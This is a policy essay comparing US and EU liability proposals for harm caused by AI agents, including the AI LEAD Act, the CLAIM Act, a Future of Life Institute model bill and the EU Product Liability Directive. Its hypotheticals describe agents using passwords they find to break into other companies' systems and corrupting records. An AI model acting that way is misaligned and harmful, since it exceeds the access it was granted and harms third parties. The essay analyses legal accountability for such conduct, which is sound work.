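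Some precautions are available only to the operator. Suppose a developer warns all its customers that its agent sometimes uses any password it finds. An operator could move its passwords somewhere safer for $1,000. If it doesn't, the agent has a 1% chance of breaking into a supplier's system and causing a $500,000 loss, so the expected harm is $5,000. If the operator reads the warning and does nothing, it may be reckless and therefore liable under the bill, so it would do better to spend the $1,000. But if it deletes the warning unread, it is at most careless, so it owes nothing under the bill and saves the $1,000. State negligence law might still hold the careless operator liable, but less reliably when the supplier's loss is purely financial.

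The developers' side of the split is also open to objection. According to 葉, Murphy wants executives to face possible prison time, but criminal law doesn't usually imprison people for a danger they merely should have noticed. A developer that isn't sure which limits on its models are reasonable might also block legitimate security work, such as a company searching its own systems for weaknesses. Developers of open-weight models would be especially uncertain, because users can remove the limits. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defences.

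It would make more sense to vary the standard by penalty than by defendant. Operators and developers alike would face prison only for recklessness, but would owe compensation for carelessness. At the Senate hearing, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm proposed stricter civil rules. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that Ohm would let people sue both developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack, and would make both strictly liable for serious injuries and deaths. Careless and reckless deployers would then owe the same compensation.

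Roll Call reported that most Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. That objection applies mainly to developers, because requiring a deployer such as an American dental practice to keep its passwords away from its agent would do little to help China.

The bill usually wouldn't help the small firm's client. The client gave the agent access to its records, so an agent that corrupts them by mistake probably hasn't hacked anything. The bill would matter if the agent found a password among those records and used it to enter another company's system. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the bill had been introduced, whereas LaCasse reported plans to introduce it. It had not become law by early December either.

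### Proposals aimed at developers

Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

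Supporters of such a rule point to a gap in existing law. According to Stanciuc, Weil told Bloomberg that existing law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted. Desai argues more broadly in *‘Strict liability’* that strict liability would shift risk from the public to the companies hoping to profit.

The draft would deter careless deployers mostly through developers. If the developer of a closed model had to pay for every failure of the small firm's agent, the firm's precautions would save the developer $40,000 a year. The developer could insist on those precautions or charge more to customers who refused. The developer of a free open-weight model would owe the same damages but couldn't do either. A draft that covered both kinds of developer would need to specify the careless firm's share of the damages, or the firm would have little reason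 to change.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) goes further and exempts deployers altogether. The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, published it in July as a model bill for legislators to adopt. The bill would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, such as those that kill at least 100 people or do $1 billion of property damage. A developer that released a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by any version of it. If several such developers contributed to a catastrophe, a victim could recover full damages from any one of them.

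The institute argues that small companies have little ability to test or fix the underlying model, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto them. The model bill would cancel contracts that make others reimburse the developer. The institute's argument is persuasive if a model helps someone design a biological weapon, since most deployers could not prevent that. It is less persuasive for a utility that connects an agent to a power network without limiting what the agent can switch off. The utility could still be liable for negligence, because the model bill leaves existing claims alone.

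One failure at the small firm is far below the threshold, but the model bill also counts harm over any 12-month period. If lost records count as property damage, 500 failures of $2 million each would reach $1 billion. It would take about 16,700 careless firms using the same model, each with a 3% yearly chance of failure, to produce that many failures in a year, compared with 50,000 careful firms. Under the model bill, the developer would then owe the whole amount and the careless firms would owe nothing.

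### Rules already on the books

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024, but businesses complained about the cost of complying and the state delayed it. In 2026 legislators replaced it with a narrower law on automated systems that influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, loan or home. The new law takes effect in January 2027. When such a system leads to unlawful discrimination, a court divides responsibility between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault.

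A letting agency that used an AI system to reject tenants without checking it for bias would therefore pay more if the developer had warned it to check, and less if the developer had hidden the problem. This fits the economic case for dividing liability by what each party could have prevented. But as with other proportionate rules, the tenant loses any share that the agency can't pay. The rule doesn't apply to the small firm, because its agent manages records and doesn't make decisions about people.

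The European Union has chosen strict liability, but mainly for manufacturers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software and AI systems as products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but courts can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

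A deployer that uses a product as supplied is not a manufacturer, however careless it is. But a deployer that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer for the parts its changes affect. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and creates a new danger or increases the risk.

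A fine-tuner can therefore be liable without fault even if the licence allowed the change. This is stricter than the AI LEAD Act, which protects authorised changes. But if the original developer foresaw that kind of fine-tuning in its risk assessment, the fine-tuner may escape liability under both laws. The European test at least depends partly on whether the change made the product more dangerous.

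The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The stated reason is to avoid hampering innovation and research. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for the software's defects, much as an American deployer would be liable in place of an unreachable developer under section 302. The company therefore has a reason to test a volunteer's model before selling a product that contains it, even though the volunteer isn't liable under the directive. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services, since that looks commercial.

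Software companies objected to strict liability, saying it would discourage innovation, while consumer groups wanted to make it easier for victims to get compensation. The directive limits the burden by letting only individuals claim, mainly for death, injury, property damage and lost data. It excludes data used for professional purposes. The small firm's business client therefore couldn't use the directive to recover $2 million, and someone whose details leaked would usually need a medically recognised psychological injury to claim.

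Careless deployers in Europe will mostly face ordinary national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to help victims prove fault in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can often sue the importer instead. Where several companies are liable, any one of them may have to pay the full damages. If no company can pay, member states can choose to compensate victims through a public or industry scheme.

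None of the published texts requires deployers to buy insurance, and reports of the Hawley–Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act don't mention one that does. So a firm with $300,000 would still have too little at stake to spend $20,000 on precautions, even if a bill made it clearly liable.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What makes a deployer liable | Does it cover the small firm? | If someone can't pay |
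|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, not law | Substantial modification or intentional misuse | Perhaps, if building the agent makes it a developer | Deployer stands in for the developer, but nobody stands in for the deployer |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in October, not law | Recklessness, according to press reports | Only if its agent hacks | No reported rule |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | No reported rule for deployers | Only if it counts as a developer | Victims can pursue the developer |
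| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Template for legislators | Nothing, since deployers are exempt | No | Any liable frontier developer may owe the full amount |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Takes effect in January 2027 | Its share of fault for unlawful discrimination | No | Victim may lose the unpaid share |
| EU Product Liability Directive | National laws due by 9 December | Substantial modification, even without fault | Not for its client's business records | Other liable companies may owe the full amount |
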